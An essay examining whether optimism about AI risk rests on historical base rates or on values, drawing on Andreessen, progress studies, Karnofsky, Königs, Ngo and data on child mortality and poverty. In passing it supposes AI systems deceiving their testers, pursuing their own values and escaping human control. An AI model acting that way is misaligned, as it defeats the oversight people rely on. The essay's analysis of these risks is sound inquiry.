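# Is technological optimism about AI risk a base rate or a value commitment?

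## The expectation that new technology turns out well

Techno-optimism is the view that technology, on the whole, makes the world better or will make it better. Many people who hold it doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about an existential catastrophe, a term for human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. Some of their reasons concern AI itself: what the software can do, and who controls it. Another reason comes from history and requires no knowledge of AI at all. In its simplest form it runs:

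1. People feared the important technologies of the past, and most of those technologies proved beneficial.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So AI will probably prove beneficial.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a strong version of this expectation in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. The essay appeared on 6 June 2023 and was nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). Andreessen wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting and automobiles to radio and the internet, set off a moral panic. He pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, which Daily Maverick describes as a collection of old newspaper alarms about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with alarms about AI going back to the 1950s. He also argued that people have predicted since the mechanical loom that machines would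 take all the jobs, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

Andreessen also conceded that many new technologies, often ones that otherwise did enormous good, had led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. The concession matters because the first premise combines a claim about fears with a claim about technologies. Past alarms that look silly today are good evidence that alarms can be wrong, but they don't show how many alarms were right, or how many harmful technologies nobody feared in time.

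In addition to citing history, he argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he called its development a "moral obligation". The essay therefore presents a historical claim, a forecast and a duty within a few pages, and readers can easily accept all three because the best supported one seems right.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Forecasters have names for the parts of such an argument, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. A builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. The family asks twenty neighbours who have had the same work done, and fifteen say it ran late. The neighbours' kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases with which the family compares its own. The *base rate* of delay in that class is fifteen in twenty, or 75 percent. The family takes the *outside view* if it forecasts from this rate alone, and the *inside view* if it forecasts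 from the builder's plans and delivery dates.

The 75 percent is also the family's *prior*, its probability of delay before it considers a given piece of evidence. Suppose the family now learns that the cabinets are already in the garage. Among the neighbours, cabinets arrived early for three of the fifteen late kitchens and four of the five that finished on time. So three of the seven kitchens with early cabinets ran late, and the family's probability of delay drops from 75 to about 43 percent. This new figure is the *posterior*.

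The base rate also depends on which neighbours the family counts. Perhaps four of the twenty hired the same builder as the family, and only one of those four had to wait. The base rate of delay in this smaller class is 25 percent. Both rates are correct, so the family cannot choose between them by counting more carefully.

In the argument about AI, the reference class is the important technologies of the past, and the base rate is the share of them that proved beneficial. Someone who uses that share as the probability that AI will be beneficial, before examining AI in particular, holds an *optimistic prior*. The simple argument stops at this prior, but evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower the probability. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals would raise it, and a claim that AI systems may come to outthink the people in charge of them would lower it.

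If 95 of every 100 past technologies turned out well, the outside view still gives AI a 5 percent chance of not turning out well, and people who worry about extinction worry that it is among the outcomes in that 5 percent.

### Progress studies and the car on the highway

The optimistic expectation is much older than AI, but its most articulate defenders today belong to progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes human progress and want more of it. Patrick Collison, of the software company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, proposed the name in *We Need a New Science of Progress*, published in the Atlantic in July 2019. They used "progress" to mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised standards of living over the past couple of centuries. They complained that no broad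 movement was trying to understand how such advances happen or to speed them up.

They asked practical questions, such as why Silicon Valley arose in California and not in Japan or Boston, and who should get research money. In 1980, they noted, the US National Institutes of Health gave scientists under 40 twelve times as much as scientists over 50, but by 2019 the older group received five times as much as the younger. They described the stakes in terms of compound growth. If living standards improve by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents, compared with about two and a half times as well off if the rate is 3 percent.

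Collison and Cowen compared progress studies, the field they were proposing, to medicine rather than biology because its purpose was to treat, not merely to understand. They kept the word "progress" although they knew it might strike some readers as "too normative". The field therefore had a goal from the start, alongside its questions about history. The founding essay contains no forecast about AI.

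Some academics did not welcome the essay. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) described their "righteous indignation" and reported that many pointed to the mass of existing work on the subject. Cowen had already answered the same complaint on his blog, Marginal Revolution, where *We need a new science of progress* (2019) replied that the essay discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. A magazine, newsletters and an online community still followed, and Collison lists them on his site.

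Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good, and many had concluded that the best answer was to reduce existential risk. Two years later one of them, Max Daniel (2021), compared effective altruism with the progress studies movement in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*. He found that the two groups mostly agreed about the past, and that both regarded the Industrial Revolution as a huge and underrated gain for human well-being. But people in progress studies worried that science and growth were slowing down, while effective altruists worried that progress would lead to more inventions like the hydrogen bomb.

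Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and philosophy of technology at The Roots of Progress, called this a good characterisation and put his own questions to the other side. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (EA/XR stands for effective altruism and existential risk), Crawford (2021) pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides agree that the trip is good and that, short of a crash, faster is better. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants a better grip on the wheel before accelerating. The progress side thinks the car is slowing down and wants to regain speed, with steering as a secondary concern.

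Crawford wanted to know whether the other side considered new technology good or bad by default. He considered it good by default, but favoured watchfulness, work on specific risks and even an occasional short moratorium. He suspected that some of his opponents would hold back every technology until somebody proved that it did not add to existential risk. "Default" here can mean either a prior, the probability of a good outcome before anyone looks at the details, or a rule about who has to make their case first. A person could think most technologies are beneficial and still want the developers of a few dangerous ones to make their case first.

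Most of those who answered him denied wanting to halt progress in general. Several argued that the world already spends around 2 percent of its output on research and development and almost nothing on preventing existential catastrophe, so the next dollar does more good in the neglected field. One participant revised the journey analogy. People on a road trip have limited time and would be foolish to drive so cautiously that they saw nothing, but a family moving permanently from a bad place to a better one loses little by arriving late, provided it arrives. In this participant's view, people in progress studies treat history as the road trip, while many effective altruists treat it as the move.

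Crawford's views on AI are more guarded than the simple argument suggests. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 exchange with Collier, he wrote that AI creates risk as any new technology does. He supported thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but opposed licences for chips or training runs. He also said he was wary of a complacent optimism that takes progress to be inevitable or automatically good, which comes close to rejecting the argument from the record as sufficient on its own.

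By late 2026, heads of AI companies had joined the industry's critics in calling for a slower pace. The US president, Donald Trump, rejected a slowdown.

### Three questions in one argument

Anyone who argues that we should press on with AI because past technologies turned out well is making three claims, about what happened in the past, what that implies for AI, and which risks are worth taking. Each claim needs a different kind of support, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another.

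The two camps largely agree on what happened, as Daniel found, but they would count somewhat different things when judging how well it turned out. Effective altruists want to include the hydrogen bomb, and some want to include factory farming, which made food cheaper for people but caused animals terrible suffering. Luck also affects the assessment. One participant in Crawford's discussion argued that nobody knows how likely a nuclear war was during the Cold War, and that a reasonable allowance for that risk would make the record look much less favorable than it does in hindsight. Historians can assess much of this, but they cannot decide by research alone whose welfare should count.

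Any conclusion about AI drawn from the record of past technology is an inference. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered this problem in 2021 using the image of a ship. Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* defines "rowing" as advancing science, technology and growth to move the ship faster, and "steering" as looking ahead and choosing where it goes. Karnofsky thought the best case for rowing was that it seems to be going well, although nobody quite knows why. A person in the year 0 could not have known whether more wealth and technology would make lives better, but the last two hundred years suggest that they do. He expected this to hold by default for at least the next few decades. He did not think the record was good enough to show that rowing will always help, and he worried most about a dramatic acceleration of progress.

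Karnofsky judged steering by the same standard and found its record poor. People had looked for cases where someone foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully changed its course, and in his opinion they had not found much. He still favoured steering, mainly because he thought climate change and advanced AI were easier to foresee than the great events of earlier centuries. That is an inside-view reason for setting aside a poor base rate. It may be sound, but when critics tell an optimist that AI differs from past technologies, the optimist can fairly reply that they are also making an exception, for their own attempts to steer it.

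The inference also leaves out the size of failures. One participant in the 2021 discussion built a small simulation in which the world economy consists of large projects whose quality, *Q*, follows a bell curve. A good project (*Q* above zero) adds *Q*³ to the value of the world, while a bad one (*Q* below zero) subtracts |*Q*|⁷, on the assumption that it is easier to destroy the world than to improve it. Moving the centre of the curve from 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations above zero changes the average project from slightly harmful to slightly beneficial, but raises the share of good projects only from about 73 to 76 percent.

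The participant made these numbers up and admitted that nobody has a realistic way of finding the true ones, so the simulation isn't evidence about actual technology. But even if most technologies turn out well, it still doesn't follow that technology does good on average, unless something limits how bad the failures can get.

Some people in progress studies prefer not to estimate the probability of doom from AI. In his exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk Magazine, Crawford said they tend to say that AI involves too many unknown unknowns for anyone to do so. Collier answered that most arguments for AI risk start from observations of existing systems and look only years or decades ahead, so the question is hard but not unknowable. Optimists who decline to give a probability of catastrophe also cannot claim that history has shown it to be small.

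People who agreed on the forecast could still disagree about which risks are worth taking. The family with a 43 percent chance of a late kitchen still has to decide whether to invite thirty people to dinner in week seven, and the neighbours cannot tell them how much the family would mind the embarrassment. With AI, the answer depends heavily on how far ahead a person looks. Daniel calculated that if the economy grew by 3 percent a year instead of 2 percent for 500 years, it would double 21 times instead of 14 and end up roughly a hundred times larger. That difference would matter about as much as anything could to a civilisation that lasts 500 years, but it is negligible for one that lasts billions of years, because physical limits end exponential growth early on and a tiny change in the odds of surviving to enjoy the rest matters more.

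The participants in Crawford's thread disagreed about how much future people count. This is a question of value, unlike the question of how long civilisation will last, which is factual but uncertain. One participant cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Crawford asked whether a cut of 0.001 percent would then be worth 10,000 years. One participant said yes, at least in the abstract. Another would not accept a ten-million-year delay for a one-point cut, because everyone now alive would die without the longer lives that better technology might have given them. Crawford said he leaned towards a morality centred on people who already exist, which might be why he cared more about speed, and that he might think differently if humans were already immortal.

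## Techno-optimism as a belief, a stance and a rule for policy

People use "techno-optimism" for a belief about how things will turn out, an attitude to life, and a preference about regulation. Someone can hold any one of these without the others. An engineer may be almost certain that a new aircraft will fly safely and still insist on every test. A patient may stay hopeful even though she knows her odds are poor. A libertarian may expect a new drug to do harm and still oppose a ban. Crawford's phrase "by default" was ambiguous in the same way. Philosophers have since tried to define techno-optimism more precisely.

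### Danaher's four premises

In 2022 John Danaher, who works on the ethics and law of technology, published one of the few systematic treatments of techno-optimism. He defined it as the stance that good prevails over bad, or will do so, and that technology does much to bring this about. The word "stance" leaves room for an attitude as well as a belief. Techno-optimism has weak, moderate and strong forms. Strong optimists are confident that technology will make good prevail more or less on its own, while weak optimists think only that technology can help good prevail if enough else goes right.

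Whatever the strength, an optimist needs four premises. Someone who is optimistic because of child health could fill them in like this:

1. Facts: far fewer children die than two centuries ago, and the number will go on falling.
2. Values: it is good when children survive and bad when they die.
3. Evaluation: by this standard, good prevails over bad.
4. Technology: vaccines, clean water and better farming did much to bring this about.

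An opponent can attack any of the four. She might dispute the figures, or object that the list of values leaves out the animals used to test the vaccines. She might accept both but weigh the items differently and conclude that the total is bad. Or she might give the credit to public health laws.

When techno-optimism is about AI, its facts premise is a forecast. Parish registers record how many children died in 1800, but there are no records of what AI will do in the coming decades, and Danaher admitted that the effects of future technology are extremely hard to anticipate. He also considered the objections that optimists value the wrong things and that technology is not enough by itself, and he concluded that strong forms of techno-optimism are difficult to justify.

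### An 80 percent chance of benefit

Peter Königs, another philosopher, thought Danaher's definition of techno-optimism was too demanding. Almost anyone would call a woman a techno-optimist if she firmly believed that technology will make the world a much better place. Under Danaher's definition, she must also have a view on the total balance of good and bad in the world, and think that technology tips it towards the good. If she puts today's balance at minus ten, because of all the suffering among wild animals, and expects technology to raise it to minus two, she doesn't qualify despite expecting an enormous improvement, because the bad would still outweigh the good.

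The definition fits single technologies even less well. A doctor can be optimistic about the gene-editing tool CRISPR without supposing that it will decide whether good prevails over evil. Danaher could depart from ordinary usage if this served the purpose of the inquiry, but Königs thought the purpose also counted against the definition. We ask whether optimism is justified because we want to know whether to speed technology up, regulate it or stop it. To decide that, we need to know whether technology makes things better or worse, and the overall balance of good and bad in the world hardly matters.

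Yet "technology makes things better" is too crude, because nobody knows for certain what a technology will do. Königs therefore defines an optimist about a technology as someone who finds the whole spread of possible outcomes favourable, given how good or bad each would be and how likely. A spread is favourable if we should prefer the technology arriving to the status quo. For example, a high chance of a large benefit with a small chance of a trivial harm is favourable.

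Königs considered a technology with roughly an 80 percent chance of doing good overall and a 20 percent chance of ending the human race. He counted anyone who accepts these odds as a pessimist, even though that person thinks the technology will probably be beneficial. He wrote that if somebody announced that we can be optimistic about AI because it has only a 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation, we would take it for a cynical joke.

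Danaher's definition does not settle whether this person is an optimist, because "will prevail" is ambiguous. Suppose she thinks the technology will make good prevail in four futures out of five. She is an optimist if the phrase means "will probably prevail", but she may not be if it means that good outweighs bad when each outcome is weighted by its probability. The fifth future could be bad enough to outweigh the other four.

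If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the average result is 0.8*b* − 0.2*L*, where *b* is the gain if the technology turns out well and *L* is the loss if humanity dies out, in the same units. This is positive only if *b* is more than a quarter of *L*. At a risk of *p*, the gain has to exceed *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss, so at 1 percent it has to exceed one ninety-ninth of the loss. Many people would refuse to trade extinction against benefits at any fixed rate. Königs did not do this calculation, and he left open how small the risk from a superintelligent AI would have to be before we should welcome it.

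The comparison with the status quo can also help the optimist. Suppose humanity faced a 25 percent chance of extinction from pandemics and war, and the technology would remove that risk but add a 20 percent risk of its own. The technology would then lower the total risk, and even a cautious person might prefer to have it. The argument that AI will prevent other disasters is therefore relevant, but optimists who make it need to estimate both the risk AI would remove and the risk it would add.

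The simple argument from history concludes that AI will probably prove beneficial, and Königs's pessimist can fully agree. She can also agree with the optimists in *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press. They hold that people are much better off than ever before, largely because of technology, and that new inventions can solve many present problems, though they admit that some technologies did no good. They can believe all this without taking a view on the worst that a new technology could do.

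### The charge that optimism is faith

Danaher also took up the objection that optimism about the future is irrational, a matter of faith presented as a forecast. Critics often make this objection, but they mean different things by it. A writer for the Genetic Literacy Project called Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto a religious catechism and asked whether he had any evidence for beliefs such as that human wants are infinite. *How to Think about Progress*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, makes the milder complaint that people naturally expect more progress because innovation has brought them ever greater material gains, but past performance does not guarantee future returns. People who expect more progress for this reason have evidence, though they may be drawing a poor inference from it. That is a different failing from faith, and better data could correct it.

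In IAI's essay *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, which draws on the philosophers Herbert Marcuse and Hannah Arendt, the author objects to an industry that advertises its benefits and rejects outside regulation. She argues that blind faith in technology can only lead to ruin, which is itself a very confident forecast.

Danaher responded by giving up the strong forms of techno-optimism and defending a modest one based on collective human agency. On this view, people acting together can use technology to bring about a good future, though technology will not produce one on its own, and it is reasonable to act in that hope.

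This is sensible, within limits. Suppose a town has until April to raise its flood wall. If the townspeople think the job is hopeless, nobody turns up, and the wall has a 10 percent chance of being ready in time. If they think they can do it, three hundred people turn up and the chance rises to 50 percent. Their optimism isn't foolish, because it helps make itself true. But the chance is still only 50 percent, and their optimism doesn't change how high the river will rise. An insurer pricing the houses behind the wall would base the premium on the number of volunteers and the height of the river, not on the town's mood.

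The reply is therefore a concession on the point that matters most to a forecaster. If a belief spurs people to act, that is a practical reason to hold it, but it is evidence about the odds only to the extent that people then do act. Fear can spur people too, so a pessimist could defend her alarm in the same way. Modest optimism is also no argument for leaving AI alone, since people who write safety standards, inspect laboratories or postpone a release are exercising collective agency too.

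### What the optimists write

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published four months after his essay on AI, sets out his creed in short sentences, many of which begin "We believe". Statistics, hopes and instructions all take the same form, so the differences between them are easy to miss. Some of his statements are easy to classify, such as the one about the Precautionary Principle, which in its strict form forbids a new technology until somebody has shown it to be safe.

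| Statement, in paraphrase | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans emit less carbon per head than a century ago | Fact about the past | Emissions records |
| Technology drives wages up | Causal claim, which he also uses as a forecast | A long spell of rising productivity and falling wages |
| The world's population can easily grow to 50 billion | Forecast | Birth rates that stay low as countries grow richer |
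| Advancing technology is among the most virtuous things people can do | Value | No observation alone |
| Risks and leaps into the unknown are good | Value | No observation alone |
| Everyone's energy use should rise a thousandfold | Goal for policy | The cost, or a different view of what energy is for |
| Society must throw out the Precautionary Principle | Rule for policy | Cases in which caution prevented a disaster |

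Andreessen's optimism is harder to classify. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation and vaccines for pandemics. The claim looks like a forecast, but he sets no deadline, so an unsolved problem can't refute it unless that problem kills everyone first.

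Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. This combines a forecast that AI will save people from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, a moral view that failing to save someone can amount to killing them, and a rule against slowing down. The forecast may well be right, but it covers only the good outcomes. The rule follows only if faster development would not cause more deaths than slowing down would, and Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths faster development might cause. He describes "existential risk" as one name for a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and says that the people captured by it suffer from *ressentiment*, a philosophers' term for festering resentment.

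Instead of references, Andreessen lists "patron saints" whose work, he says, will turn the reader into a techno-optimist. They include Adam Smith, the Pessimists Archive account, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The list also includes the philosopher Nick Land, from whom Andreessen takes his term for the union of technology and markets, the "techno-capital machine". Andreessen is sure that people will always be the masters of technology, while Land expects humans to lose control of it and looks forward to that. Yet both think technology should accelerate, so this shared rule can't simply follow from their forecasts.

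Crawford is more open about his purpose in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a moral defence of material progress that he hopes will give scientists, engineers and founders a sense of what their work is for. He considers science, technology and industry good because they promote human well-being, not for their own sake. His view that material progress leads to human progress is thus a factual claim with a value attached, and someone could argue against it by finding material advances that left people worse off. He published the draft in instalments, and in December 2025 he announced in his newsletter, *The Roots of Progress*, that MIT Press would publish a revised version.

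One of Jason Crawford's chapters is about "solutionism", the attitude that problems are real, including the ones that progress causes, and that people should try to solve them. On *Jason Crawford*, the Freethink author page where the magazine republishes the chapters, he answers the charge of faith by arguing that believing in the next solution is not blind optimism, since humans are problem-solving animals. That description is fair, and it is some evidence that humans will solve more problems, but it is much weaker evidence that they will solve a particular problem before it does its damage.

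Crawford made a similar point in discussion with effective altruists. He argued that economists have plenty of experience with raising growth and can experiment as they go, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in the future and nobody will get a chance to make mistakes and correct them. He meant this as a reason to doubt that work to prevent such a catastrophe would succeed, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that the usual cycle of problem and solution will deal with AI's risks.

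The physicist David Deutsch comes closest to separating the principle from the forecast. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an email exchange with the science journalist John Horgan, he defined optimism as the proposition that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, which people can acquire through reason and science, limited only by the laws of physics. He added separately that he expected progress to continue, and that he was slightly more confident of this than before because the idea was catching on.

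The laws of physics would have allowed a doctor in 1900 to cure an infected wound with penicillin. But nobody discovered the drug until 1928, and until then patients died of a soluble problem. Deutsch's principle is therefore compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe, and researchers trying to learn how to control AI could adopt it. Deutsch himself doesn't equate solubility with safety. When Horgan asked what worried him most, he said that people with evil ideologies might hold weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for protecting everyone else.

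Near the end of his manifesto, Andreessen quotes Deutsch on our duty to be optimistic. Deutsch bases this duty on the future being open and dependent on what people do, which is little reason to expect it to go well. But a few lines earlier, Andreessen had promised to explain to the fearful that the future is bright.

### An optimist who makes an exception for AI

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied sympathetically to Andreessen. He thinks that techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history and that even its best critics fail to grasp the scale of the benefits. He also described some very large failures, including nuclear near-misses and factory farming, but said he would still be an optimist if these were the main problem.

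He changes his mind because of how technology did good. Free people used it to pursue what they valued, and on the whole they made the world better by their own standards. AI systems that make their own decisions will push the world towards whatever *they* value. If their values are as good as ours or better, things may continue to improve. If not, past success is little guide to what will happen, because it came from humans making the choices.

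Ngo's best guess is that AIs will be wise and kind and will help people become better. He still declines to call himself a techno-optimist, because humanity would get no second attempt if it lost control. He is roughly a real-life version of Königs's pessimist, although he gives no percentages. His case still depends on a forecast that AI will far surpass human intelligence and become an agent with its own values. Andreessen, who thinks AI has no goals, can reject that forecast and keep his confidence in the old process.

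Ngo also argued that the history optimists cite supports patience. If growth has kept accelerating for thousands of years despite every setback, a few years of caution about AI are unlikely to end it, so anyone who trusts that record enough to expect AI to go well should also expect progress to survive a delay. An optimist could reply that people would die during the delay even if growth recovered afterwards. Ngo takes such losses seriously, but this objection concerns the harm done by waiting rather than the risk of stagnation.

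### Forecasts with conditions attached

Pessimists write manifestos too. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with present harms to marginalised communities. It examines each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and the room it leaves for human choice.

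The three disagree about nearly everything. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR's researchers want communities to have the right to refuse harmful systems. But Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as more or less fixed unless society makes one radical change. They call their study a snapshot, and a single text from each camp can't show what most of its members think.

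"Determinism" may also be too strong a word, because the confident forecast in each of the three texts depends on whether society adopts the author's own policy. A doctor is not a fatalist for telling a smoker that he will die young unless he quits. This condition makes the forecasts hard to check. If AI goes moderately well in a world with some regulation, Andreessen can say that it would have gone better with none, and MIRI's authors can say that the regulation saved us or that the danger is still ahead.

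Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a pragmatic approach instead, in which governments judge ideas by their practical consequences, monitor how systems perform and revise the rules as they learn. This seems right for harms that people can observe and repair. It helps less with extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the consequences.

### Four tests for a prior

Sorting sentences is of limited use, since anyone can phrase a commitment as a forecast. A prior is evidential if someone formed it from observations and could abandon it in response to new ones. Four tests help determine whether a prior is evidential. An expectation that fails them may still be correct, and it may express a respectable value, but its holder shouldn't cite history as the reason for it.

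A person with an evidential prior can name the reference class it came from. "Technology" is not specific enough, because it doesn't settle whether to count weapons or inventions that governments banned before they could do much harm. The success rate for the problems on Andreessen's list is 100 percent, but only because he picked problems that had solutions. To get a base rate, he would have to choose the cases before he knew how they ended.

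An optimist whose estimate is a prior can also say what would change her mind, and by how much. Suppose she gives AI a 95 percent chance of turning out well, or odds of 19 to 1. She agrees in advance that some observation, such as advanced systems regularly deceiving their testers, would be five times as likely if AI were going to turn out badly. Once researchers observe it, her odds fall to 19 to 5, and her probability to about 79 percent. If she stays at 95 percent whatever they find, she isn't treating the number as a prior. Andreessen says he believes in testing ideas empirically, but when he attributes his opponents' fears to resentment, he gives himself a reason to ignore any evidence they bring. Pessimists should likewise say which results would lower their estimate of doom.

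A rule for technology policy should also apply consistently across technologies. If "most technology turns out well, so don't slow it down" is a good rule for AI, it should also be a good rule for engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. Most optimists make an exception here, as Deutsch does for weapons of mass destruction. The exception is sensible, but it implies that some feature of a technology, perhaps its capacity to kill on a vast scale, can override the general record. The optimist then has to examine whether AI has that feature, which the history of technologies like electric lighting can't show.

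People who favor caution also face hard cases, such as the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. Ngo attributes six of those years to precautions the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved the vaccine. Anyone who would hold back AI until its makers prove it safe should say whether they would apply the same standard to a vaccine and, if not, why.

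Finally, the burden of proof should be the same for both sides. Deutsch names two ways of getting this wrong in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, according to a columnist for Bizcommunity. A blind optimist proceeds as if she knew that nothing bad will happen, while a blind pessimist avoids everything that she doesn't know to be safe. Andreessen objects to the second error, arguing that the Precautionary Principle would have prevented nearly all progress since fire, and that the failure to build nuclear power stations on a large scale was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. But he also describes delay as a form of murder, which moves the whole burden onto the people who want to slow down.

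Königs's definition suggests a fairer arrangement, because it requires estimates of what would happen both with and without the technology. Crawford has asked for much the same from people who worry about existential risk. He pointed out that every available path carries some risk, and asked which path would reduce the danger, what would be lost compared with faster progress, and how certain anyone is of either answer. People who want to go faster should have to answer those questions too.

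## What the historical record of technology shows and how it is scored

For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives similar figures for ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca, imperial China, Renaissance Europe and 17 hunter-gatherer societies. The evidence from skeletons and parish registers is patchy, but it can be checked against population growth. If couples have four children on average and nearly all survive, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past usually had more than four, yet the world's population grew by only 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so many children must have died. Today about 4 percent of children die before age 15, and the rate has fallen in every country.

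The historical record is the best evidence optimists have, and the psychologist Steven Pinker collected much of it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that health, wealth, equal rights, democracy, happiness and much else have improved over the past 250 to 300 years. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, suggests that Pinker's book may be the paradigm case of optimism about the present. Pinker and Tupy (2025), in *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, repeat the case against writers nostalgic for medieval Christendom and credit knowledge rather than prayer for the decline in early death.

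### Four measures of welfare

The most recent figures for child deaths come from Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*. Those for life expectancy come from Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and those for early poverty from Pinker and Tupy. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, estimated the death toll of great famines since 1870. The dates in the last column are from Karnofsky's *Has life gotten better?: the post-industrial era*, and some may only mark the year the data begin.

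| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Improving since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns who die before the age of five | More than 2 in 5 (1800), nearly 1 in 4 (1950) | 1 in 27 (2024) | 1800 |
| World life expectancy at birth | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) | 1870 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | About 90 percent (around 1800) | About 9 or 10 percent | 1820 |
| Deaths in great famines | Nearly a million a year (1870 to 1980) | Less than a tenth of that | 1860 |

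Child survival accounts for much, but not all, of the rise in life expectancy. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy has increased at all ages* uses French records to show that adults also live much longer than they used to, and that survival at older ages has mattered even more in recent decades. Covid-19 interrupted the trend. Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows* (2025) reports a full recovery by 2023, to 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, but WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that the lost gains have not fully returned. The two use different estimates, and their disagreement is small compared with a gain of forty years.

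The poverty figure depends on the choice of poverty line. Pinker and Tupy's figure for extreme poverty, less than 9 percent, was close to the World Bank's estimate using a line of $2.15 a day. In June 2025 the Bank raised the line to $3, which puts about a tenth of the world below it. Nobody surveyed household incomes around 1800, so the starting figure is a reconstruction. The economic historian Michail Moatsos priced a basket of basic needs and found that about three quarters of people could not afford it in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018. His method lowers the starting point by some 15 percentage points but leaves the trend much the same.

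WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) finds that the decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60 percent since about 2015. The figures cover 2024, before the large cuts in foreign aid. Reuters's *UN: About 4.9 Million Children Under 5 Died in 2024* (2026) reports that global health aid fell by just under 27 percent in 2025, and the Gates Foundation has warned that the cuts are reversing progress on child survival.

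### Before the charts begin

Karnofsky wanted to know whether life improves whenever people learn to do more, as these figures alone might suggest, but he noticed that most of the usual charts start too late to test this. For *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the overview of his series, he recorded the starting dates of all but one of the figures in the part of *Enlightenment Now* that argues for progress. Only 6 of the 73 begin before 1700, and only one, the size of the world economy, begins before 1300. He did not blame Pinker for this, since the book is about the period since the Enlightenment.

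The longer record shows much less improvement. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky found no sign that child mortality fell between about 400 BCE and the modern era. Europeans grew no taller for most of the same period. Men who lived before agriculture were probably between 1.60 and 1.68 metres tall, and European men thousands of years later were between about 1.64 and 1.69. Incomes rose at some point between the first farms and the Roman Empire, then stayed flat for about a thousand years.

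Karnofsky thinks farming, which may be the most important technology people have adopted, made life worse for the average person. Settled societies had rulers and often slaves, and he guesses that their rates of violent death were about double those of nomadic bands. He could not identify any clear way the first farmers were better off. So it is quite plausible that for several thousand years people became richer and more powerful without living better lives.

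Karnofsky acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. If prehistoric people died as young as some archaeologists think, health may have been improving slowly all along, and he would be more confident that further technology will help. If hunter-gatherers turn out to have been very happy, he might conclude that technology has done more harm than good. His chart of quality of life since prehistory mostly shows estimated income per person on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts the same. He assumed that three quarters of the people who lived before farming were nomadic and egalitarian, and counted that way of life as equal to a fourfold increase in income. He called the number somewhat arbitrary and chose it to fit his belief that quality of life in the distant past was still well below today's.

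The improvement comes from one unusual period, the last two centuries, so an optimist who calls it a law of history has to explain why the law did not apply for the previous ten thousand years. This doesn't cast doubt on the improvement itself.

### Who gets the credit

Parrou and Kraus attribute the fall in child deaths to science, sanitation and economic growth, and mention trained midwives, clean water, antibiotics, food and vaccines. They report that vaccines alone have saved an estimated 154 million lives in fifty years. That estimate comes from research led by the World Health Organization, which attributes about 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality over the period to vaccination.

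Other researchers have tried to measure the separate contributions, with mixed results. The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the growth in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water caused nearly half the fall in deaths in large American cities early in the twentieth century, but other economists found a much smaller effect after correcting and extending the data. A city council also has to approve, fund and maintain a filtration plant, so even with a perfect estimate of the plant's effect, we would not know how to divide the credit between the engineers and the council.

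Suppose a vaccine saves 100 children, but only because a nurse brings it to them. All 100 would have died if either the vaccine or the nurse had been missing, so each gets credit for saving 100 lives. The credit adds up to 200 lives, though only 100 children were saved. Splitting it equally would be a convention, and no data could show that it was the right one.

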